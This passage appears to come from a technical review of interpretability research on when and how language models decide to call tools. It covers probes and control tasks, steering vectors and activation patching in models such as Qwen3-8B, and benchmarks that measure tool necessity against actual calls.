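Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this effect. They studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the internal states of an older language model called ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The tags follow no rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define

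selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The network could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy on the real task is little evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

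Linear probes are therefore a sensible choice for tool-call studies, but their 71.2 per cent accuracy on random tags shows that they memorise too. An equivalent control for tool calls would give each tool a random label, "call" or "no call", and apply it to every request that comes with that tool. A probe that learned these labels easily could also have scored well on the real ones by recognising topics.

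Researchers can tailor such controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can use only position. To beat this second control, a probe must separate successful from failed states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling labels separately within BFCL's Simple and Irrelevance parts would test for the dataset shortcut in the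 same way.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks for assuming that a model's states contain nothing that helps with a random task. If the states identify each word clearly, that alone makes random tags easier to learn. The paper's own probing method scored 74.5 per cent on the control task, although other tests in the paper suggested that this method was the least prone to learning the task by itself. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect that a probe learned the task by itself, but it doesn't prove it.

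### What the prompt can't determine

A probe that reads only the pre-generation state must give the same prediction every time the model runs on a given prompt, because that state is the same in every run, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. The randomness comes later, when the program samples each token, so even a perfect probe can't predict how sampling will make the runs differ.

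Suppose a model calls a tool in 70 per cent of its runs on one prompt. A probe that predicts "call" is right 70 per cent of the time, and one that predicts "no call" is right 30 per cent of the time. There is no third option, so no pre-generation probe can do better than 70 per cent on this prompt. If q is the share of runs with a call, then

highest possible accuracy = max(q, 1 − q)

The limit disappears when the model always picks the most likely token, because every run is then identical.

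A probe can have a high AUROC even when many decisions are still open. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, each run once. It would always call a tool on 35 of them, never on another 35, and 70 per cent of the time on the remaining 30. A probe that output these exact probabilities would predict about 91 of the 100 outcomes correctly, and its AUROC would be 0.96. Esakkiraja and colleagues report scores above 0.95 in three of four tests, so nearly a third of the decisions could still be open when the reasoning begins. Checking this would require running each prompt many times and measuring how often the model calls a tool.

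The paper argues that the model can encode its choice before it deliberates in text. Predicting the choice can't establish that order, even when every run ends the same way. For example, a model that works out 17 × 24 in its reasoning may reach 408 every time. The prompt determines the answer from the start, and a probe might learn to predict some of the answer's properties, but the model still has to do the multiplication.

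The speak-or-stay-silent task is a real case of this kind. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with eight sampled runs per prompt. At a sampling temperature of 0.8, all eight runs earned the same reward on about 15 of every 16 prompts, which means they made the same choice, so the prompt mostly determined the outcome. But before the reasoning began, a probe on the original model reached an AUROC of only 0.664, against 0.631 for a text classifier. The probe's AUROC stayed near that level until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end.

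Agreement between runs depends on how the model samples. At a temperature of 1.0, with 16 runs per prompt and longer training, all the runs agreed on only about 3 prompts in 16. Some of that drop is expected, because 16 runs are less likely than eight to all agree by chance.

Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to decide without reasoning first. Before it had written anything, a probe predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text classifier. If a model has committed to a choice by the end of the prompt, a probe should predict that choice almost perfectly even when the wording doesn't reveal it, as happened here. The probes on tool calls score nearly as high, but without a text baseline we can't tell whether the wording reveals those decisions.

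The most informative test cases are requests where the model makes the same choice in every run but a good text classifier predicts the opposite. If a pre-generation probe also predicts these choices correctly, neither wording nor sampling luck can explain its success.

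## What inside the model produces the call?

A good probe score can't show what produces a tool call, so researchers have turned to patching and steering to study both whether a model calls a tool and which tool it calls.

### A change of one verb

Gong and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a prompt that turns a tool call into a written answer. In coding tasks, changing one verb is often enough. Their prompts offer Qwen3-8B a single tool, write_file, and describe a function in a few lines. When the request begins "Save the function body in solve.py", the model calls the tool. Changing only "Save" to "Explore" makes it reply in text.

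Each of the 500 pairs matches an execution verb (add, build, complete, save or write) with an analysis verb (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study). The method was developed on 300 pairs and tested on the other 200. The set includes only pairs in which the execution verb led to a call and the analysis verb did not, so the perfect contrast between the two groups results from selection. The model ran without reasoning, so its first token shows whether it chose to make a call.

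These pairs show that a probe can be accurate without finding what controls the call. A linear probe can tell execution prompts from analysis prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 as early as layer 1. The model has done very little with the request by then, so the probe is presumably detecting the verb. The direction that later controls the call barely separates the two groups in the first fifteen layers, and the separation grows sharply only in layers 20 to 23.

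### The state at layer 24

Gong and colleagues looked for the state that determines the call by patching states from each execution prompt into the matching analysis prompt, one layer and one token at a time. Patching was most effective at the verb in early layers and at the last prompt token in later layers. At layer 24, patching the last token's state produced a call on every held-out analysis prompt.

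The swap already works at layer 24, with 12 of the model's 36 layers still to run. This is more informative than success at some layer, which was guaranteed because a swap at the very end of the network would automatically reproduce the other prompt's output.

The swap replaces the whole state, including anything specific to that coding task. To isolate what the pairs have in common, the researchers averaged the difference over the 300 training pairs:

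v = average of (h_execution − h_analysis)

Here h is the hidden state at the last prompt token as it enters layer 24, and v is the tool-call vector. Adding v to the state produced a call on all of the analysis test prompts, and subtracting it prevented all of the calls on the execution test prompts.

They also measured the effect on the call marker's logit, its raw score before softmax. The average logit was 25.11 on analysis prompts and 32.28 on execution prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector raised the first figure to 32.50, and subtracting it lowered the second to 24.80. Dividing each change by the gap gives

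sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / 7.17 = 7.39 / 7.17 ≈ 1.03

necessity = (32.28 − 24.80) / 7.17 = 7.48 / 7.17 ≈ 1.04

A score of 1 means that the vector moves the logit as far as changing the verb does. Subtracting the vector moves an execution state to roughly where analysis states lie, and the model stops making calls. This doesn't show that the model could never make a call without this direction, so "necessity" is a strong word for the second score.

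As a check, the researchers fitted separate vectors at neighbouring layers and tested them on another set of prompts. At layer 22, adding the vector produced calls on 82.0 per cent of analysis prompts, and subtracting it still left calls on 45.7 per cent of execution prompts. Of the four layers tested, layer 24 was the earliest where both interventions worked completely. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect at the other layers, but at layer 24 they produced calls on 18.7 per cent of analysis prompts. Some of those prompts must have been close enough to a call that a random disturbance could trigger one.

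### Other tools and longer conversations

The vector comes from requests to write or discuss code, so it might have worked only on such requests. Gong and colleagues tried it on web searches, SQL database queries and sending email, with 100 pairs of prompts for each. Adding the vector produced a call on every prompt that had not led to one without it, and subtracting it prevented every call. A random vector changed none of these decisions. The test was fairly easy, because the prompts kept the original scaffold and again differed only in the opening verb. The researchers also adjusted the vector's length for each tool, using separate training examples.

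Conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, are a harder test because the model has at least 5,385 tokens of context and 16 or more tools, and has often made several calls already. The researchers applied the coding vector at full strength without refitting it. Subtracting it suppressed 36.7 per cent of the calls Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it induced a call on 70.0 per cent of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors suppressed 1.5 per cent of calls and induced none.

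Nearly two-thirds of the calls therefore still happened, although the subtraction lowered the marker's logit by 5.55 on average. In a real support conversation, the history and the customer's problem may favour a call much more strongly than one verb in a coding request does. The vector evidently influences these calls strongly, but subtracting the amount that separates "write" from "discuss" isn't always enough to prevent one.

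The team also wrote 600 requests that imply a need for a tool without instructing the model to do anything, such as questions that begin "Is it true that", and selected 160 on which Qwen3-8B made a call. Subtracting the vector suppressed 93.1 per cent of those calls. At one and a half times the strength, it suppressed all of them, while a random vector suppressed 16.2 per cent. The direction therefore captures more than the ten verbs used to find it.

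### A default that some requests suppress

Gong and colleagues argue that the verb "write" does relatively little to produce a call. In their account, the prompt scaffold already makes a call likely once the user sets a task, and verbs such as "discuss" suppress it.

They tested the scaffold's influence by deleting parts of it. The table shows the average probability that Qwen3-8B begins its response with the call marker. The neutral verbs were "consider", "handle", "take", "use" and "process".

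| Parts of the scaffold present | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role instructions, tool description, format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions, format template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Role instructions, filler as long as the tool description, format template | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Role instructions, tool description | less than 0.000001 | less than 0.000001 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

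The format template has by far the largest effect. It requires each call to be enclosed in a particular pair of tags, and the opening tag is the call marker. With the template alone, the model begins a call even when the user asks it to discuss something. When the tool description is added, whether the model begins a call depends on the verb in the user's request. Filler text of the same length as the description has part of this effect, so prompt length also contributes.

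The strength of the default depends on what counts as a neutral request. On a separate set of 300 tasks, Qwen3-8B made calls on 86.7 per cent of requests with a neutral verb, but on only 32.3 per cent when the prompt gave the task without a verb. Verbs such as "handle" and "process" already imply some kind of action. The model made no calls in response to greetings, empty messages or unrelated questions.

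A verb's effect also depends on whether the available tool can do what the user asks. When the only tool was write_file, requests that began with "Review" led to a call 4 per cent of the time, and those that began with "Write" did so 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced write_file with a tool for submitting reviews, the rates were 100 per cent for "Review" and 34 per cent for "Write".

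### Inside layers 20 to 23

Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's state separately. In Qwen3-8B, the difference between execution and analysis prompts develops in layers 20 to 23, where the MLPs supply 77.7 per cent of it.

The researchers broke down the MLPs' contribution with transcoders. These are separately trained networks that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of many features, each of which adds a fixed direction to the hidden state. Features that were more active on analysis prompts accounted for about twice as much of the difference as features that were more active on execution prompts. One of the analysis features, in layer 23, points towards words such as "nowhere", "none" and "nothing", and the training examples that activate it most strongly are requests to discuss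 or explore.

To test whether such features suppress calls, the team switched off the five with the largest suppressing effect. Calls on analysis prompts rose from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent. When the team instead switched off five random suppressing features from the same layers, the rate was 2.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the five features suppress calls. However, most analysis prompts still produced no call, and switching off the five features moved the hidden state only 8.8 per cent of the way towards an execution prompt.

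In another experiment, the researchers shifted the hidden state along the tool-call vector and left the rest unchanged. About a quarter of the way from the analysis end to the execution end, the model made a call on 58 per cent of prompts, and at three-quarters of the way it did so on 99.5 per cent. Together with the five-feature test, these figures suggest that the model calls the tool over most of the range and stops only near the analysis end, as we would expect if calling were the default. The comparison between the two experiments is rough, because the interventions differed and the 58 per cent comes from execution prompts.

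One result fits the account less well. Replacing the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 on execution prompts with those from analysis prompts lowered the call rate only from 100 to 93 per cent. The reverse swap raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3 to 95 per cent. These MLPs seem to be needed to suppress a call, but their output alone rarely suppresses one.

### From the vector to the first token

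In the layers after 24, the model has to convert this state into a call marker. Gong and colleagues found three attention heads that attend more to the format template on execution prompts. Adding the tool-call vector to an analysis prompt raised all three heads' direct contribution to the marker to nearly its level on execution prompts. One head's contribution rose from 11.13 to 24.43, compared with 24.58 on execution prompts.

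A contribution of this kind doesn't establish that a head has much effect by itself. Copying the output of another of the three heads from an execution run into an analysis run produced no new calls. A single MLP feature in layer 34, which responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions, had a much larger effect. Setting it to its execution value produced calls on 37.0 per cent of analysis prompts, compared with 6.5 per cent for a control feature.

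No small circuit accounted for the choice. An automated search found 18 components of Qwen3-8B that could restore the whole difference in score between the two kinds of prompt, but random sets of 18 restored 97.7 per cent of it. In a different search, the researchers had to keep 100,000 connections to recover 81 per cent of the difference. The tool-call vector is compact because it captures the combined effect of many parts of the model at one point.

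### Seven models

Gong and colleagues repeated the work on six more models and fitted a separate vector for each. The table shows how often each vector changed the outcome. "New tools" is the average across the search, SQL and email tests, and "implicit requests" are requests without an instruction.

| Model | Layers left to run | New tools, changed | τ²-Bench calls suppressed | τ²-Bench calls induced | Implicit requests, suppressed |
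| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 87.7% | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 100.0% | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 91.1% | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 100.0% | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 15 | 100.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5 | 43.0% | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% |

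Granite is the weakest case. Its vector suppressed only about a third of calls on implicit requests, though raising the strength by half increased this to 88.5 per cent. Qwen3.5-4B's vector suppressed calls well in τ²-Bench but induced hardly any, even though the researchers had built it from the benchmark's telecom conversations and tested it on the same part of the benchmark.

For both Qwen3.5 models, the vector was added just before the last layer, where it can influence little except the output itself. These two results are therefore weaker evidence of a decision formed earlier in the network. The random control is also a concern for Qwen3.5-9B, because a random vector at one and a half times the normal strength suppressed 73.8 per cent of the model's calls on implicit requests.

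In all seven models, features more active on analysis prompts contributed 1.3 to 3.3 times as much to the difference as features more active on execution prompts. The suppression account therefore has some support beyond Qwen3-8B, though Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the account rests on selected pairs with a fixed scaffold. The vector also works on implicit requests, which shows that those requests reach a similar state, but the model may arrive at it differently. The study doesn't examine whether a call names the right tool or completes the task.

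### Raising and lowering the call rate

Researchers can also derive a tool-call vector from ordinary questions. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a search engine, a calculator and a Python interpreter, with a system prompt that made tool use optional. They ranked a few thousand questions about obscure facts, arithmetic, dates and word sorting by the probability of the call marker. Their vector is the difference in average hidden state between the top and bottom tenth of each type of question. They added it at strength α to every token's state at one layer.

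When they offered the tools one at a time, raising α from −2 to +3 increased the call rate from nearly zero to between 79 and 100 per cent, depending on the tool, though some calls at +3 were malformed. With all three tools available and no steering, five models called a tool on 7 to 83 per cent of questions. An α of −2 reduced this to zero in every model. At +2, four of them called a tool on every question and Qwen3-4B did so on 82 per cent. For models that reason before they act, the researchers had to bypass the reasoning.

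Adding the vector mostly did not change which tool the model chose. At a strength of +2, Qwen3-4B used search for all of its calls on factual questions, the calculator for 99 per cent of its calls on arithmetic, and Python for 90 per cent of its calls on dates and word sorting. Gemma 4 E4B and gpt-oss-20b rarely chose Python at any strength, and strong steering made them call tools that did not exist.

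Chen and colleagues also tested six tools that were not used to build the vector, including email and weather. With α at −2, the log-probability of a call fell by 20.1 to 26.8. A drop of 20 makes a call about 500 million times less likely. For five of the six tools, this drop was larger than the one from a vector built specifically for that tool and scaled to the same length.

Steering also improved the answers. On questions about the least-known tenth of subjects in PopQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-4B was right 29 per cent of the time and hardly ever searched. With steering and a live search engine, it was right 56 per cent of the time. According to the paper's abstract, the added calls "land precisely" on questions the model can't answer. In a separate test across all levels of popularity, steering did add more searches for obscure subjects than for famous ones. But when the model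 reached 56 per cent, it made about 1.1 searches per question, so it was searching on nearly every question and hardly selecting among them.

The vector worked most reliably in layers 21 to 24 of Qwen3-4B, a depth similar to the one Gong and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B with a different method. It did very little before layer 7, and its effect became erratic close to the output. At layer 27, a strength of −2 lowered the log-probability of a call by 11.6, but a strength of −4 lowered it by only 3.9.

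In another test, Chen and colleagues gave every hidden state the same value along this direction, instead of adding a fixed amount to each. Raising that value from two standard deviations below the usual average to three above it increased Gemma's call rate from 1 to 100 per cent, but Qwen3-4B's only from 1 to 16 per cent. They suggest that the call also depends on other differences between questions, which adding a vector preserves. The fixed values may also have shifted the hidden states less than the strongest additions did.

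In the other test, they removed the direction from the hidden states. Calls rose from 5 to 11 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 37 to 90 per cent in Gemma, so neither model needs the direction in order to call a tool. The average state has a negative value along the direction, so setting that value to zero moves the model towards calling. Gemma also became much less selective. With only the search tool available, it had searched for 95 per cent of obscure subjects and 69 per cent of famous ones, and after the removal it searched for 99 and 97 per cent. The direction seems to adjust how readily a model calls a tool and, in Gemma, to carry much of the information about when not to call one.

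### Choosing the tool

Once a model has started a call, it has to name a tool. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* isolates this step by putting the opening of the call into the prompt, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the model would have made a call on its own.

The researchers built a tool vector for each of 15 tools by averaging the model's last-layer states over two example requests. To redirect a weather request to the translation tool, they changed the state at the last prompt token once and then let the model write normally:

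h′ = h + α (m_translate − m_weather)

Here m is the tool vector and α is the strength. With 15 tools, there are 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of an original tool and a target. The table shows how often the model switched to the target on requests that were not used to compute the tool vectors.

| Model | First token matches the target | Full name matches the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83% | 56% |
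| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 88% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 98% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 99% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 60% |

Without steering, none of these models named the target in more than 3 of the 210 pairs. A sentence encoder could identify the right tool from the request about as well as the hidden states could, so steering is the better evidence that the hidden state affects the choice.

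The columns differ because four of the tools' names begin with "get": get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions. An earlier version of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* counted a switch as successful if the beginning of the name matched, so writing get_weather when the target was get_news counted as a success. That version reported success rates of 77 to 100 per cent, and the abstract on the conference page still gives them. The current version requires the full name, so 56 to 78 per cent is the range to cite for models with at least 4 billion parameters.

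The shared beginning also limits how well the method can do. An edit after the last layer affects only the next token. If that token is "get", the model completes the name as it would have without the edit, whichever of the four "get" tools was the target. The edit can therefore redirect a request for one of the other 11 tools to any of the remaining 10 and to at most one "get" tool, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 pairs. It can redirect a request for a "get" tool to any of the 11 others, but when the target is another "get" tool, the model normally still produces the original name. This adds 4 × 11 = 44 pairs. The maximum is 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79 per cent, and the two best models managed 163. When the researchers renamed the tools, Gemma 3 4B's successes rose from 103 to 182 in a version of the test that used eight example requests per tool.

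Collections of real tools cause the same difficulty. In a list of 15 programming interfaces from ToolBench, three from each of five domains, names within a domain begin the same way. Across the eight models, steering reached the right domain 87 to 100 per cent of the time, but the right tool only 23 to 37 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the domain's three tools would give 33 per cent. Steering also failed on a set of ten similar sports tools; the model named another tool from the list instead. If two tools do almost the same thing, such as sending an email and sending a message, their example requests will be alike, and subtracting one average from the other leaves little to steer with.

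Some requests are so specific that they are hard to steer. For "Calculate 15 * 37", the models tended to choose the calculator whichever tool was the target. On newly written requests for real tool lists, steering three of the models produced the target tool's full name in 6 to 19 of 30 cases, depending on the model and the list. Steering with a random vector produced it in at most one case.

### A choice of tool or a push on its name?

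Each output token has its own direction in the last layer, and moving the hidden state along it raises that token's score. A tool vector might work just by raising the score of the target tool's name. At the last layer, this is nearly all it can do, because no more layers follow. The earlier version of the paper found that a vector along the output direction alone switched the first token in 93 to 100 per cent of cases.

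At middle layers, where an edit can still change what the later layers compute, the current version reports a difference between the steering and output directions. The hidden states of base models also support this. At layer 28 of the Qwen 3 4B base model, the researchers identified the right tool for 61 per cent of BFCL requests by comparing the state with tool vectors. Using the output directions, they identified it for 28 per cent, about the level of chance. By the last layer, both methods reached 62 per cent. The model therefore represents something about the tool in its middle layers before that information takes the form of a name. Tool vectors there are unlikely to contain only a push on the first token, though the model may not use the information that the researchers could read.

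Patching gives some idea of where in the model the tool is chosen. In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the output of two attention heads in layer 17 with their output on a request for another tool had the largest effect on the model's confidence in the correct tool. In Qwen 3 4B, the effect was spread over many heads and MLPs, so the two models don't share an obvious mechanism.

Once steering has changed the tool name, the model generates arguments to fit the new tool without further steering. When the researchers redirected "Set alarm for 7am" to the stock-price tool, Gemma 3 4B generated a call for the price of AAPL, and Llama 3.1 8B generated one with a made-up ticker, ALRM. Writing the new tool's name into the prompt, without editing the hidden state, produced arguments in the right form about as often as steering did (70 per cent either way for Gemma).

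## Does the agent know when it needs a tool, and does it act on that?

Suppose a user asks for 504 × 61 and the agent has a calculator. Whether the model needs the calculator depends on how reliably it multiplies without one, and need doesn't determine whether it makes the call. Researchers can measure need by taking the tool away and checking the model's answers, then train one probe to predict need and another to predict calls. Several studies have found that need is easy to predict from a model's hidden states, even when the model often chooses wrongly whether to call a tool. They conclude that these models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

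### Wrong answers and missing calls

In *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a request needed an external tool. The models answered "Yes" or "No" and then briefly explained their answer. The researchers' method, MeCo, scores the hidden state at the "Yes" or "No" along a chosen direction. They found this direction by prompting the model to show either strong or weak awareness of its own limits and taking the main direction in which the resulting states differed. Correct "Yes" answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, while correct "No" answers tend to score lower than wrong ones, so MeCo uses a separate cut-off for each word to decide which answers to trust.

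On requests from MetaTool, MeCo raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's answers from 58.3 to 74.0 per cent when the prompt contained no examples. Adjusting the cut-off on the model's probability of "Yes" raised it only to 62.7 per cent. With examples and background in the prompt, MeCo's gain shrank to about three points. The hidden state can evidently carry information that the model's stated answer misses. But Li and colleagues used the same correct answers for every model, regardless of what each could do unaided, and they scored what the models said about needing a tool rather than whether they called one.

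*ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined actual tool calls. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe distinguished requests that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.9996. The published rates fit a test set with 96 requests of each kind, in which the model called a tool on 11 of the requests that needed one and 14 of those that didn't.

Differences in wording between the two groups may account for much of that AUROC, because the researchers formed the groups by filtering requests from public datasets. Their shuffled-label control doesn't rule this out.

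They then steered the model with vectors built from the difference in average state between the two groups. They added the vectors when the probe predicted with high confidence that the request needed a tool, and subtracted them when it predicted the opposite with high confidence. With this steering, the model made 34 of the 96 needed calls and 5 unneeded ones. When they added the vectors to every request, the model made 35 needed calls and 48 unneeded ones. The vectors therefore encourage calls whether or not the request needs one, and the probe makes the steering selective.

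Even with this help, the model still missed nearly two-thirds of the needed calls. Wang and colleagues point out that a call only counts if the model writes an exact tag, which it has to choose over ordinary words early in the response. A model this small may be bad at producing the tag, whatever its hidden state contains.

### Labels from the model's own failures

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that labels separately for each model whether a tool is needed. Of its 18 task environments, 15 can be solved with one tool call and three involve a chain of three calls. A third of the environments test calculation, a third factual knowledge, and a third the ability to follow a procedure such as a computer program. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy knowledge question asks for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about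 an invented place that appears only in the documents the tool searches.

The researchers had each model attempt every task without tools, and labelled the tasks it failed as needing a tool for that model. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, using 900 single-call tasks, and tested it on another 2,250. Across six models, the largest of which was Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B.

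Difficulty is a confound because, without tools, the models solved on average 69 per cent of easy tasks, 54 per cent of medium ones and 16 per cent of hard ones. A probe that detected hard tasks would therefore predict need quite well. Within each difficulty level, the AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96, but each level mixes 15 kinds of task. A probe could do well within a level by learning that a model usually fails at some kinds, such as cryptographic hashes, and usually succeeds at others, such as dates.

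### Asking the model to hold back

By default, the models called tools far more than they needed to. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482. Telling them to use tools only if necessary reduced the average by only 0.06 calls per task.

Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced tool calls by 0.46 per task and accuracy by 8.4 points. The cuts were also poorly targeted. The models cut fewer calls on hard tasks than on easy ones (0.35 against 0.55 per task) but lost more accuracy on them (11.1 points against 6.3).

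The researchers also told the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. On Qwen3-14B, this reduced tool calls by 28 per cent and lowered accuracy from 93.7 to 92.0 per cent. One setting of the probe-based method described below reduced calls by 32 per cent, with 94.1 per cent accuracy.

Instructing the Llama models to reason nearly eliminated their valid tool calls. Llama 3.1 8B went from about 3,700 valid calls to two, and its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B stopped making valid calls, and its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent. The models wrote that they were going to use a tool without producing a call that the program could run.

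A model that announces a tool call and then fails to write one has still expressed a need for a tool. It failed at producing the call, so the collapse is little evidence of whether its reasoning had judged the need correctly. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* treats the collapse as its most striking evidence that models hold knowledge they can't express, since the probe still works on both models. The Qwen results are a fairer comparison between reasoning and the probe.

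### Putting the probe's prediction into the response

The researchers' own method, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's response. If the predicted probability that a tool is needed is below a threshold, the response begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it begins "I need to use a tool for this question." The model writes the rest and can still go against that opening.

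With the threshold at 0.5, the six models made 38 per cent fewer calls on average and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The change in accuracy varied widely between models. Qwen3-1.7B gained 0.1 points, while Qwen3-32B lost 4.0 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8. Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2, but the probe explains little of that gain, because the model largely did not follow the advice in the opening sentence and its accuracy stayed between 88.4 and 89.2 per cent at every threshold. The other five models lost an average of 3.1 points.

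On the three-step tasks, the Llama models had the opposite problem and called tools too rarely. The best threshold for Llama 3.1 8B raised its calls by 35 per cent and its accuracy from 40.2 to 60.2 per cent. Where the method works, it corrects both calling too often and calling too rarely.

An appendix keeps the opening sentences but replaces the probe with three signals from the model's own output. The first is the model's rating, from 0 to 100, of its confidence in answering without tools. The second is the probability that it answers "No" when asked whether it can solve the task alone. The third is the probability that its response begins with the call marker. These results are for Qwen3-4B, which scored 89.2 per cent with 0.94 calls per task by default.

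| Signal | Accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task | Accuracy at a lower call rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden-state probe | 90.4% | 84.8% (0.46 calls) |
| Asked whether it can solve the task | 87.1% | 81.4% (0.50 calls) |
| Stated confidence | no such setting | 82.4% (0.52 calls) |
| Probability of the call marker | 85.6% | 78.4% (0.45 calls) |

Stated confidence was too coarse for fine control because so many tasks received the same score that three different cut-offs gave identical results. The probe did better in every comparison, but only by about 2 to 6 points, and unlike the other signals, it was trained on 900 labelled tasks.

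### Need or difficulty?

To test whether difficulty alone was enough, the same researchers trained a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a threshold of 0.7, Qwen3-4B reached 82.2 per cent accuracy with 0.469 calls per task using this probe, compared with 84.8 per cent and 0.456 calls using the probe trained on need. Labels based on the model's own failures are therefore somewhat more useful, but difficulty labels provide most of the benefit. The comparison slightly favours the need probe, which was trained on 900 examples, including medium tasks, while the difficulty probe was trained on 600. The researchers caution that the result doesn't establish that the need probe is independent of surface signs of difficulty.

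A probe that detects the model's assessment of its own limits should also work on kinds of task it wasn't trained on. In one test, the researchers trained the probe on only three of the five single-call environments in each category, and it controlled calls about as well as before. However, they evaluated it on all five environments, so most of the test tasks were of kinds it had been trained on.

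In a harder test, they applied Qwen3-4B's probe without retraining to six sets of open-ended factual questions. Its AUROC fell from 0.95 to between 0.68 and 0.80. Retraining on each set gave 0.64 to 0.84, so unfamiliar data was not the only problem. Some of the original score probably came from cues that these questions lack. For example, a trillion-scale multiplication looks harder than 12 + 7, but a question about an obscure film may look just like one about a famous film.

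### Ten attempts without a tool

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured need more strictly. They ran each question ten times without tools, at a sampling temperature of 0.7, and defined need as

need = 0 if all ten answers are correct, and 1 otherwise

This is a strict standard. A model that answers a question correctly 95 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of answering it correctly ten times in a row, so about four in ten such questions would count as needing a tool. The standard also gets stricter with more attempts. Going from five runs to 15 raised the average share of arithmetic questions that needed a tool from 26.2 to 34.7 per cent.

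The researchers then offered four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. For Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic results were:

| | Called the calculator | Did not call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed it | 438 | 140 |
| Did not need it | 1,526 | 1,896 |

The mismatches are the 140 missed calls and the 1,526 unneeded ones:

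(140 + 1,526) / 4,000 = 1,666 / 4,000 ≈ 41.7 per cent

Nearly all of these errors are unneeded calls. The model needed the calculator on only 578 of the 4,000 problems, so if it had never called it, the mismatch would have been about 14.5 per cent. The model still called the calculator more often when it needed it, on 76 per cent of those problems compared with 45 per cent of the others.

The table below shows the same calculations for all four models. Cheng and colleagues report the mismatch rates, and the other columns are calculated from their counts.

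| Model and questions | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch if it never called |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
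| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TruthfulQA | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

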